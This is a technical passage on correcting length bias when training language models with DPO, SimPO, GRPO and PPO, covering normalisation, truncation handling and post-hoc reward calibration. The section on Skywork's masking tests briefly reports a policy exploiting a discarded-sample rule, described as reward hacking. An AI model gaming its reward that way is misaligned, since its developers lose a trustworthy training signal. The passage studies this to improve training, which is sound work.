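In the example, both averages are 0.01, so the margin is zero. The margin is positive only if the chosen response's tokens gain more on average than the rejected response's tokens. Long responses also no longer dominate the update, because each token's weight is proportional to β/L instead of β.

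Dividing by length makes the reward much smaller, so β has to be larger. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training chat models, settled on β = 5, versus 0.1 in its ordinary DPO run. At the start of training, β = 5 with length normalization gives each token of a 50-token response the same weight as ordinary DPO with β = 0.1, but it gives each token of a 500-token response a tenth of that weight. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding length normalization to its loss significantly hurt results on two chat benchmarks, and noted that the change in effect lowers β. The worse results may be due more to the lower effective β than to the correction for length.

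Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, went further and dropped the starting model π₀ from the reward. Their loss is −log σ(m), with

m = (β/L₊) · log π(y₊|x) − (β/L₋) · log π(y₋|x) − δ,

where δ is a target margin that the chosen response should exceed.

Without π₀, dividing by length matters more, because a longer response usually has a lower total log-probability, as in machine translation. If tokens average −1, a 300-token response totals −300 and a 100-token one totals −100, but dividing by length gives both a score of −1. To rank the longer response higher by its total, training would have to raise its average above −0.33 per token, assuming the shorter response's total didn't change. Meng and colleagues argue that this pressure inflates the probability of long sequences and makes degenerate text more likely.

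They tested this by removing the division. The Base runs started from a model with only supervised fine-tuning, and the Instruct runs started from a released chat model. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, and Arena-Hard figures are raw win rates. Average lengths, in parentheses, are comparable only within a benchmark.

| Training | Base, AlpacaEval | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
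|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% (1,868) | 16.6% (699) | 32.1% (2,193) | 21.0% (539) |
| SimPO without the division | 11.9% (2,345) | 9.4% (851) | 19.1% (2,067) | 16.3% (679) |
| DPO | 15.1% (1,477) | 10.4% (628) | 26.8% (1,808) | 16.3% (518) |
| DPO with the division | 21.0% | 15.2% | 21.7% | 15.6% |

Without the division by length, SimPO's win rate fell in all four comparisons, and its answers grew by 22% to 26% in three of them. In the fourth, Instruct on AlpacaEval, the win rate fell by 13 points even though answers got 6% shorter, so longer answers can't explain the whole decline. Meng and colleagues also report long, repetitive output from the models trained without the division. Removing it multiplies the reward by length, which acts like a much larger β unless β is reduced to match, so some of the damage could come from the larger scale of the reward.

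SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval were longer than DPO's, by 26% in the Base runs and 21% in the Instruct runs. But the rank correlation between a response's average log-probability and its length was lower for SimPO (0.34) than for DPO (0.59) or for SimPO without the division by length (0.82). Meng and colleagues caution that this correlation does not fully reflect how long a model's answers will be.

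For DPO, dividing by length helped the Base model and hurt the Instruct model. Meng and colleagues point out that the Base preference data had a strong length bias, while chosen and rejected answers in the Instruct data had similar lengths. DPO's log-ratio also offsets some of the effect of length without the division, because it subtracts π₀'s log-probability, which falls with length too. *TELLER* (2026), which trains a model to link table entries to a knowledge base, fits the idea that the effect of the division depends on the data. Its chosen and rejected responses differed in length, and removing the division cut accuracy from 79.4% to 69.5% in the first training round and from 81.9% to 79.4% in the second.

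*Tulu 3* is often the reason people choose length-normalized DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm*, for instance, follows its recommendation. The evidence behind that choice is thinner than its influence suggests. On an early version of the model, average benchmark scores were:

| Method | β | Passes over the data | Learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | – | 55.7 |
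| Ordinary DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 57.3 |

The best score came from a run with a single pass over the data, but the comparison includes no single-pass run of ordinary DPO. With three passes and the same learning rate, the normalized version only matched or slightly beat ordinary DPO when β was 10 or more. Two SimPO runs scored 51.8 and 52.9, below the model they started from.

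*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) searched a wider range of settings and found that DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO scored about the same at their best. The normalized methods did better on average across all the settings. If that holds generally, dividing by length mostly makes a good setting easier to find, although the *Tulu 3* scores show that it is still easy to choose a bad one.

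Averaging also introduces its own dependence on length. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found that a few outlier tokens account for much of the change in a response's likelihood under DPO. In one model, most tokens' log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. One such token lowers the average by 0.1 in a 100-token response and by 0.02 in a 500-token one. Their method combines length normalization with a term that keeps the total probability of the two responses steady, and it outperformed normalization alone.

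The division removes the extra margin that a response earns just by having more tokens. It does not change which response in a pair counts as better. In the Instruct runs, for example, a reward model chose the pairs. If such a model scores padded answers higher, they are still the chosen responses, and the policy can still learn to write like them.

### Dividing the loss

GRPO has a separate source of length bias that would exist even with a perfect reward. The original version averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then averages over responses. Leaving out clipping, each token of response i therefore gets a weight proportional to

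Aᵢ/Lᵢ.

With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets a push of −0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets only −0.001. Training discourages the long wrong answer less. For correct answers the effect reverses, and short ones get the stronger encouragement. Take a group with two correct and two wrong answers, one of each at 200 tokens and at 800:

| Response | Advantage | Weight per token |
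|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | 1 | 0.005 |
| Correct, 800 tokens | 1 | 0.00125 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −1 | −0.00125 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −1 | −0.005 |

The reward has only two levels here, but the update treats the responses as if there were four, with a long wrong answer ranked above a short wrong one.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias while studying why reasoning models write more as training goes on. They argued that the loss caused part of this growth, which many researchers had read as a sign of better reasoning. They also found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula has no such term. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every training sequence has the same length.

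Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, so that every token of a wrong answer gets the same push however long the answer is. It also stops dividing advantages by their spread. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew at first in both runs, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO avoided that and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test benchmarks, with no loss of reasoning performance. Because Dr. GRPO changes both the length term and the scaling of advantages, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the length term.

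Other results suggest that the growth comes from wrong answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that with GRPO's per-response averaging, one small model's wrong answers became much longer than its correct ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler method produced longer outputs when it trained on both correct and incorrect responses than on correct ones alone.

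*DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system for reasoning models, uses a token-level loss instead. It adds up the loss over all tokens in a group and divides by the group's total token count, so every token in the group has the same weight apart from its advantage. *DAPO* argues that with per-response averaging, the model learns too little from good long answers and is not discouraged enough from producing gibberish and repetition in bad ones. Adding the token-level loss raised accuracy on competition maths only from 41% to 42%, but *DAPO* reports that it also made training more stable and the growth in response length healthier.

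A token-level loss gives long responses more total influence, which causes a different problem when wrong answers are longer. If half the answers in a group are correct and average 500 tokens, while the wrong half average 1,000, the wrong answers have twice as much total influence on the update. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this a systematic negative bias. "Bias" may be too strong a word, because Liu, Chen and colleagues' derivation also gives each token its full advantage, whatever the response's length. Even so, an update that mostly pushes the model away from wrong answers could be less stable.

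In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise. They averaged over tokens separately for responses with positive and negative advantages, then weighted each average by its number of responses. In the example above, this gives the two halves equal influence again, and a wrong answer doesn't get a lighter push for being longer. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks at the end of training.

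| Model and training data | Per-response average | Token-level average | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The balanced version performed best in three of the four settings, though sometimes by a very small margin. Neither of the older rules was consistently better than the other. With the 7B model, the token-level average beat the per-response average on both datasets at its best point in training, but had fallen behind on one of them by the end. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between models to the lengths of their answers. The 7B model's answers varied more in length, which makes weighting each response equally more harmful. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger gap between the lengths of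 its correct and wrong answers, which makes the token-level average unbalanced.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 variant of GRPO, brings back division by length in another form. It compares the new and old policies using the ratio of their probabilities for the whole response, raised to the power 1/L. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) show that this puts a factor of 1/L into the update, as in GRPO. They argue that GSPO makes the bias worse because its clipping discards more wrong answers than correct ones, and the remaining correct answers push the model toward shorter responses. In their runs with a vision-language model, answers grew longer under GRPO but became much shorter under GSPO.

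The fix multiplies each response's term by the response's length, L, which cancels the 1/L factor. Compared with GSPO, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 37.3% to 41.3%, and its average response length from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens. A 30-billion-parameter model's average score on two competition benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 80.0%, and its responses grew from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens.

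So the same kind of correction made answers longer here, while Dr. GRPO kept them from growing. Dividing by length favours shorter good answers and longer bad ones, and the overall effect depends on which kind of answer dominates the updates. The choice of training problems also affects length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder maths problems to the vision-language model's training data, its answers grew even under GSPO.

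This can matter for chat models trained with a reward model, because answers that score below their group's average get negative advantages, just as wrong maths answers do. If answers get longer during such a run, the cause may be the loss rather than the reward model. One sign would be that low-scoring answers are getting longer while high-scoring ones are not. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls the choice of normalization "a difference most people don't know they're choosing". It is easy to miss because it can be a single line of code.

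### Dividing the reward score

Replacing r with r/L looks like the most direct correction for a biased reward model. There is even a simple case in which it seems to work. If the score is quality q plus a bias of b per token, then

r/L = (q + bL)/L = q/L + b.

Dividing by length turns the bias into a constant, which has no effect on training, but it also turns quality into quality per token. Two equally good answers with q = 2 now score 0.02 at 100 tokens and 0.01 at 200, not counting b, so the shorter one scores higher. If q were −2 for both, the longer one would score higher.

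Whether q is positive or negative means nothing, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Suppose answer A has 100 tokens and a score of 1, and answer B has 200 tokens and a score of 3. B has an 88% chance of being preferred whatever constant one adds to both scores, but after division by length, the constant decides the winner:

| Added to both scores | A (100 tokens) | B (200 tokens) | Higher |
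|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/100 = 0.010 | 3/200 = 0.015 | B |
| 5 | 6/100 = 0.060 | 8/200 = 0.040 | A |
| −5 | −4/100 = −0.040 | −2/200 = −0.010 | B |

The ranking flips when the constant passes 1. A large enough positive constant makes the shortest answer rank first, and a large enough negative one makes the longest rank first. The constant can also differ between prompts, so dividing by length could favor short answers for some prompts and long answers for others.

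Subtracting each prompt's average score before dividing by length gives the scores a consistent zero, but above-average answers still gain by being short and below-average ones by being long. The result, (r − mean r)/L, has the same form as the weights in the original GRPO loss, which Dr. GRPO modified to remove this length bias.

The implied penalty per token also shrinks as answers get longer. Near length L, one more token lowers r/L by about r/L². For an answer with a score of 2, that is 0.0002 at 100 tokens and 0.000002 at 1,000, so the penalty nearly vanishes for the answers most likely to be padded. Dividing by length shrinks the scores as well. A 1-point gap between two 200-token answers becomes 0.005, which the KL term in PPO would overwhelm unless β were reduced too.

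Dividing a reward r by response length L is easier to defend when the reward has a meaningful zero. If a verifiable reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, division turns the 1 into 1/L and leaves the 0 unchanged, so changing the length of a wrong answer can't raise its reward. The rule is still harsh, because doubling the length of a correct answer halves its reward. For reward model scores, no published training run appears to compare r/L with the alternatives, so the argument against r/L is based on arithmetic.

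### Which division corrects a biased reward model

If a reward model scores a padded answer too high, that answer gets a positive advantage it shouldn't have. Dr. GRPO, the token-level loss and the balanced average all take the advantage as given, so they reinforce the padding. They only remove or change a length preference that the training algorithm adds.

Dividing the log-probability by length changes the implicit reward that DPO and SimPO train. This can counter length bias in that reward, especially when chosen and rejected answers differ in length, but it can't correct the preferences of a separate reward model that labeled the pairs. Of these operations, only dividing the score changes a separate reward model's output, and the size of the change depends on an arbitrary offset. Subtracting a length term from the score avoids that problem.

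## Discarding, masking or punishing overlong samples

A length limit affects only the responses that reach it, unlike length penalties and normalization, which affect every response. Reinforcement learning runs set a maximum response length to save computation, and generation stops there even in the middle of a sentence. Researchers must then decide how training should treat the cut-off response.

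### The options

They can:

- score it as a failure, either the same as a wrong answer or lower
- punish it by degrees, with a deduction that starts before the limit and grows toward it
- mask it, which means leaving its tokens out of the loss
- remove it entirely, and perhaps put another sample in its place

Unlike a removed response, a masked one can still count toward the group average that GRPO compares the other responses with. For example, a group of eight responses to one prompt might have three correct, two wrong and three cut off. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The table gives the advantages before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

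| Treatment of cut-off responses | Group average | Correct | Wrong | Cut off | Total for the five finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 1.125 |
| Score −1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Score 0, then mask | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.375 | none | 1.125 |
| Remove | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | none | 0 |

The last column shows how strongly the update favors finishing, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Scoring truncated responses −1 favors finishing most, but the update then neither reinforces nor discourages the wrong answers. If one of the correct responses had also been cut off, the group average would fall to −0.25, and training would reinforce the wrong answers because they ended in time.

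GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the comparison somewhat. A correct answer's advantage becomes 0.82 if cut-off responses are removed, 1.29 if they score 0, and 1.15 if they score −1. The advantage is smaller at −1 than at 0 because the lower score also widens the spread of rewards.

Removing a response and replacing it with a finished one to the same prompt has about the same effect as only removing it, except that the group stays the same size.

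### What a discarded sample leaves out

Discarding long responses only looks like a length correction, because a discarded response can't make long answers either more or less likely.

If cut-off responses score 0, the quantity that training maximizes for a prompt is

P(finish) · average reward of finished responses.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, point out that training can raise either factor, making the policy finish more often or give better answers when it does finish. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, show that removing cut-off responses from both the policy update and the baseline leaves only the second factor. Their proof treats a whole response as a single action, so the result may not hold exactly for token-by-token updates.

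Suppose a model can solve a problem in a thorough style or a brief one. The thorough style finishes within the length limit 10% of the time, and 90% of its finished answers are correct. The brief style always finishes and is correct 70% of the time. Counting cut-off responses as failures gives the thorough style an average reward of 0.09 and the brief one 0.70. Discarding them instead raises the thorough style's average to 0.90, above the brief style's 0.70, so training shifts toward answers that rarely finish.

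Removing overlong samples can lower or raise the average answer length, depending on whether the shorter or longer finished responses score higher. If the longer ones do, answers grow toward the limit, and nothing discourages the policy from crossing it.

A related method discards long samples whether or not they hit a length limit. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) trained a reasoning model on only the shortest 8 of 24 responses to each prompt. On hard problems, the average response still grew from about 12,000 tokens before reinforcement learning to 14,900 after it, compared with 18,200 after ordinary GRPO.

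Masking cut-off responses but keeping them in the baseline restores some pressure to finish. In the group of eight, this lowers the baseline from 0.6 to 0.375, which adds 0.225 to the advantage of every finished response, right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues derive the same extra term for PPO. This term favors finishing whenever finished responses score higher on average than cut-off ones.

### The early RLHF version

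In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried discarding overlong outputs during PPO training with learned reward models. When an output passed a length threshold, they replaced it with a random output from the same batch, so that no update would encourage the long one. They set each threshold 24 tokens above the approximate average length of the SFT model's answers, at 124 tokens for WebGPT, 224 for Stack and 74 for RLCD. They added the 24 tokens to keep training stable, and found that stricter limits generally made it harder to increase the reward.

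Even so, the reward did not rise on two of the three datasets, probably partly because the thresholds were close to the average, so the swap must have replaced many ordinary answers. Each replacement was a duplicate from elsewhere in the batch, which left fewer distinct examples to learn from.

Nearly all the later evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, mostly on maths. Length limits in this setting run to thousands of tokens, and a response cut off at the limit usually has no final answer to check.

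### Filtering and soft punishment in DAPO

By default, *DAPO* scored cut-off responses as failures. The paper argues that this adds noise to the reward, because sound reasoning can lose out only for being long. Its overlong filtering masks the loss of those responses. Its other remedy, soft overlong punishment, adds a length term to the correctness reward:

- 0 if L is at most 16,384 tokens
- −(L − 16,384)/4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
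- −1 if L is above 20,480

Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −1. Length doesn't affect the score below the punishment zone, but inside it each extra token lowers the score by about 0.00024. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the zone, therefore gets 0.5. A correct answer that just fits within the limit gets 0, which is still higher than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

*DAPO* added its techniques one at a time while training a 32-billion-parameter model, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024:

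| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + overlong filtering | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41% |

Each score averages 32 attempts per problem. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, gives the standard deviation of such an average as about 1.2 points, so the 6-point gain from filtering is hard to attribute to sampling noise, while the 3-point gain from soft punishment could be partly noise. Each technique's measured gain might also have been different if the techniques had been added in another order. *DAPO* doesn't make clear whether filtering stayed on once soft punishment was added, which matters because a masked response can't also be punished.

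### Skywork's tests of masking

He and colleagues tested masking on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 8,000 tokens. At the start of a similar run with the same limit, about 40% of responses were cut off. Over that run's first 100 steps, training accuracy rose mainly because more responses finished, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. Masking was meant to direct training toward better answers.

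Three rows of the table above compare versions that handle cut-off responses differently. One version scored them 0 without masking them, one masked them after computing the group average, and one removed them before computing it.

When cut-off responses were removed, accuracy among finished responses rose as intended, but the share of cut-off responses also rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. He et al. call this a form of reward hacking, and it is the result expected from the argument about the two factors. Masking after the average gave results between the other two.

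The three models were equally accurate on AIME 2024 when allowed 32,000 tokens, enough for most responses to finish. Punishment therefore had not cost the model any ability that masking preserved. He and colleagues suggest that removal may have been less effective because its batches shrank as more responses were excluded from the update.

Training without a mask, as in the final recipe, also made the model much more concise. In the main run, the 8,000-token stage cut average length on AIME 2024 from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at similar accuracy. Length and accuracy both rose when the limit was later raised, so the earlier shortening hadn't stopped the model from learning to use more tokens.

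### Masking with graded scores

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar comparison with PPO on coding problems whose solutions earn graded scores. They cut responses off at 32,768 tokens. When they left cut-off responses out of both the policy update and the training of the value function, the reward of finished responses improved, but the share of responses cut off approached 100%. With no filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Leaving cut-off responses out of only the policy update gave the highest reward of the three.

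That version still collapsed in two of three repeat runs. It also collapsed on AIME 2024, where its best accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 64.1% for PPO with no filtering. Zhou and colleagues got stable training only after two further changes to how the value function learns. They gave less weight to prompts with widely varying rewards and used smaller batches to limit the effect of a few extreme gradients.

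### When masking helps and when it hurts

Masking should help when the length limit cuts off sound reasoning, and hurt when most of the cut-off responses ramble and would otherwise lower the reward. Which effect is larger depends on how the limit compares with the length the problems need.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* tested this by raising the limit in four stages and training with and without filtering at each one. At 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were too long at first, filtering clearly helped. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 tokens and gone at 24,000. At 32,000 tokens, the model trained without filtering did better:

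| Benchmark | With filtering | Without filtering |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 45.1% | 48.0% |

The AIME differences are barely larger than sampling noise, but all four are in the same direction. This is still true when the models are allowed to write up to 64,000 tokens. The report attributes the advantage to more concise answers.

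*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, also found that filtering helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000. More of the responses cut off at 8,000 tokens were reasoning that needed more tokens to finish, whereas those cut off at 20,000 were more often repetitive or never-ending.

These two results conflict with Skywork's at 8,000 tokens, where masking did not improve accuracy. The starting models differ, which may explain the conflict. Removing overlong samples also has no consistent effect on length, as the selection argument implies. *Part I* reports that filtering made responses longer at the 20,000-token limit but shorter at 8,000, whereas in Skywork's runs masking kept them longer at 8,000.

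Rambling does not always spread when it goes unpunished. *Part I* found that, in runs starting from instruction-tuned models, repetitive, never-ending text made up a growing share of the overlong responses. Filtering reduced that share and kept it low. The paper's explanation is that penalizing unfinished text as wrong interferes with learning when to stop.

Masking can be made more selective, to separate sound reasoning from rambling. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trained coding models and masked a response that reached the length limit only if it wasn't repeating itself, which they checked by comparing its last 128 tokens with the 128 before. They also masked only a random share of the responses that qualified. When they masked everything, performance peaked early and then fell rapidly. When they masked less, it rose more slowly but peaked higher.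 The selective version was more stable than either full masking or none and ended with the best performance. But masking just 30% made responses grow about as fast as masking all of them, so changing the share gives little control over length.

### Truncation as the whole penalty

The only length penalty in *DLER* (October 2025) is a score of 0 for any response longer than 4,000 tokens, however good its reasoning. Earlier work had found that this kind of truncation reduces accuracy. *DLER* attributes the drop to the training algorithm and makes three changes to it.

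*DLER* mainly changes how advantages are scaled. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which becomes small when nearly every response scores 0. If one response out of 16 is correct and within the limit, its advantage is 0.94 before scaling and 3.9 after. A correct response in a group where half are correct gets 1.0 after scaling. *DLER* still subtracts the group average but divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch. If that is 0.4, the two advantages become 2.3 and 1.25, so a lone success in a mostly truncated group dominates the update less.

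With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling under GRPO. With batch-wide scaling, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended roughly 3 points higher at a similar length. Based on runs without *DLER*'s tight limit, *Part I* also recommends combining the group average with a batch-wide standard deviation.

Batch-wide scaling alone did not restore the starting model's accuracy. *DLER* also raised the upper clipping limit, because the clipped tokens were often words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that begin a new line of reasoning. It also replaced prompts whose responses all scored the same. At the start of training, all 16 responses scored 0 for about half of the prompts. Later, nearly 40% of prompts had only correct responses, which were typically short. Without the replacement, average length settled near 2,000 tokens even though the limit was 4,000.

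The full recipe gave these results, with length averaged over five maths benchmarks:

| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 29.8% | 34.4% | 10,499 | 2,466 (−77%) |
| 7B | 55.4% | 55.6% | 7,747 | 2,405 (−69%) |

Accuracy rose on all five benchmarks for both models. With a limit of 6,000 tokens, a stronger 8-billion-parameter model's responses became less than half as long, but its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. *DLER* attributes the drop to training data that was too easy for that model, and recovered the lost accuracy by merging part of the update back into the original weights.

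*DLER* also tried more elaborate penalties within the same recipe, including a cosine-shaped one and the LASER bonus. These shifted the balance between accuracy and length but did not improve on the trade-offs that truncation could achieve. Truncation also needed the least compute for training, since generation stops at the limit. These results fit the view that some failures blamed on length penalties come from the rest of the training algorithm, although all the comparisons used maths problems.

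### What carries over to reward-model scores

The selection argument holds for any kind of reward, so removing cut-off responses also weakens the incentive to finish responses in preference training. Zhou and colleagues' coding runs are the closest test because their scores are graded, but those scores measure how well a program works and have no built-in bias toward longer responses.

Scoring a cut-off response as a failure is harder with a reward model, because 0 has no fixed meaning. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the SFT model's answers averaged −0.45 on WebGPT and 4.4 on RLCD. At least at first, a score of 0 would have punished cut-off answers severely on RLCD but rewarded them on WebGPT. It is safer to set the score relative to the group, such as one standard deviation below its lowest-scoring finished response. *DAPO*'s deduction of up to 1 point would need rescaling for the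 same reason.

Leaving the reward model's own score in place carries a different risk, because a reward model with a strong length bias may score unfinished text highly. Masking the cut-off answers after computing the group average can then backfire. If five finished answers average 1.0 and three cut-off ones average 1.8, the group average is 1.3, and the finished answers get an average advantage of −0.3, which would discourage finishing even though the same term encouraged it in maths.

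Like other threshold penalties, even a well-chosen punishment does not reduce length bias below the limit. Lowering the limit would remove more padding but also cut off answers to prompts that call for detail. Maths training can tolerate a tight limit because a correctness check, unlike a biased reward model, shows when shorter reasoning no longer works.

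## Calibrating scores after training by fitting and subtracting the length trend

Post-hoc calibration measures each reward model's length trend and subtracts it from the model's scores. A fixed penalty doesn't adapt to the reward model, and a length limit doesn't correct the bias in ordinary-length answers.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024; ICLR 2025) describes the method. The method requires only each answer's score and length in characters, with no human labels or access to the reward model's weights.

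### What the method assumes

The method treats each score as the sum of two parts:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(L).

Here q is the answer's true quality and b(L) is a bonus that depends only on length. The score gap between two answers is then the gap in quality plus b(L₁) − b(L₂). Nobody observes q or b separately, so estimating b takes three assumptions:

- Quality is unrelated to length. Over the whole batch, answers of one length are on average as good as answers of any other length.
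- The batch has enough answers near every length that matters.
- The bonus changes smoothly, so answers of 500 and 510 characters get nearly the same one.

The method depends mainly on the first assumption. If it holds, the average score at each length is b(L) plus a constant, and any trend in the averages is bias. If longer answers in the batch really are better, the method removes credit they deserve as if it were bias. The researchers accept that the assumption can fail for some sets of prompts, such as one where every prompt asks for a concise answer.

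### From a straight line to LOWESS

The simplest estimate of the length trend b(L) is a straight line. Subtracting it is equivalent to applying a length penalty with α set to remove the correlation between score and length. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models underrate long correct answers. If a model's scores fall with length, the line slopes down, so subtracting it raises the scores of long answers relative to short ones.

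*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) fits a straight line to correct scores for length when comparing trained models. For each prompt, the researchers first express an answer's score and length as standard deviations above or below the average for the reference model's answers, which keeps prompts that call for long answers from distorting the slope. They then fit one slope k to all of a trained model's answers, subtract k times the standardized length from the standardized score, and convert the result back to the original scale.

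Suppose the reference model's answers to a prompt average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and their scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A trained model's 300-token answer with a score of 3 is two standard deviations above average on both measures. If k is 0.4, the correction subtracts 0.4 · 2 = 0.8 standard deviations from the score, which leaves it 1.2 above average. The corrected score is 2 + 0.5 · 1.2 = 2.6.

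If the bias levels off, a straight line removes too much at some lengths and too little at others. A more flexible estimate of the trend at length L is the average score of all answers whose length is within some distance of L. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* sets that distance to the average difference in length between the two answers in a pair. It leaves a pair uncorrected if fewer than 10 answers fall within that distance.

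The right distance is hard to choose because a narrow window holds too few answers for a reliable average, while a wide one blurs real changes in the trend. The average is also inaccurate at the ends of the length range. Suppose the trend rises by 0.001 per character, the shortest answer has 100 characters, and the window extends 600 characters each way. That answer's window then contains only answers of 100 to 700 characters. If their lengths are spread evenly, their average score is 0.3 above the trend at 100 characters.

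LOWESS deals with both problems. Cleveland (1979), in *Robust Locally Weighted Regression and Smoothing Scatterplots*, introduced it as a way to draw a smooth curve through scattered points. To estimate the trend at length L, it works as follows:

1. Take the answers closest in length to L. The bandwidth sets what share of the batch to use, so a bandwidth of 1/3 and a batch of 300,000 answers give the nearest 100,000.
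2. Weight each of these answers by (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance from L and D is the distance of the farthest one. This tricube weight is 1 at L itself, 0.67 halfway out and 0.02 nine tenths of the way out.
3. Fit a straight line to the weighted scores. The line's height at L is the first estimate of the trend there.
4. After doing this for every answer, find how far each score lies from the trend. If s is the median of these distances, multiply the weight of an answer at distance e by (1 − (e/6s)²)², or by zero if e is more than 6s. An answer at a distance of 3s keeps 56% of its weight.
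5. Refit the lines with the new weights. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* repeats steps 4 and 5 three times.
6. Subtract the final trend from each score.

The neighborhood holds a fixed number of answers, so it widens where answers are sparse. The local line can slope, which removes most of the error at the shortest and longest lengths. Down-weighting outliers keeps a few extreme scores from distorting the curve.

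The method has since become a standard baseline. *CoLD* (2025) corrects length bias in reward models that judge the steps of a maths solution, and its baselines include both the local average and the locally weighted version.

### Settings, data and cost

The bandwidth is the main setting. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* uses 1/3 for its two large batches (about 150,000 and 300,000 scores) and 0.9 for RewardBench, which has only 5,970 scores. The paper calls 1/3 the default in statsmodels, the Python library it relies on, but the library's documentation gives 2/3, so anyone repeating the work should set the value explicitly.

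The choice of bandwidth seems to matter little on average. The mean improvement on RewardBench stayed between 2.68 and 2.96 points for bandwidths from 0.1 to 1.0. Wider bandwidths reduced both the largest gains and the largest losses. A bandwidth of 0.9 allows only gentle bends in the curve, so most of the improvement does not depend on fitting the length trend in detail.

The researchers also fitted the curve to random subsets of RewardBench, from half of the pairs down to 1%, or about 30 pairs. LOWESS improved accuracy fairly consistently across these sizes, while the local average worked better with more data. They conclude that a few hundred scored answers are enough.

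Calibrating 300,000 scores took about 30 seconds on a single CPU. Answers of the same length share one trend value, which avoids the far slower process of running a separate regression for every answer. The statsmodels library can also fit lines only at spaced lengths and interpolate between them. For large datasets, its documentation suggests a spacing of 1% of the range, which requires about a hundred regressions per pass.

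### One pair of answers and partial calibration

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the same prompt, and LOWESS has estimated the trend at their lengths:

| Answer | Score | Trend at that length | Score minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 characters | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 900 characters | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Before calibration, the longer answer scores 0.4 higher. But 900-character answers typically score 0.6 higher than 300-character ones, so its lead is smaller than expected from length alone. After the length trend is subtracted, the shorter answer leads by 0.2.

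Here, the penalty of 0.001 per character discussed earlier would give the same result, because the trend happens to rise by 0.001 per character. If the trend instead leveled off by 2,000 characters, the penalty would still subtract 0.6 more from a 2,600-character answer than from a 2,000-character one, while calibration would subtract the same amount from both.

With partial calibration, the corrected score is r − γf(L), so the longer answer's lead in the example is 0.4 − 0.6γ. The preference flips only when γ is above 2/3:

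| γ | Longer answer's lead | Chance that the longer answer is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
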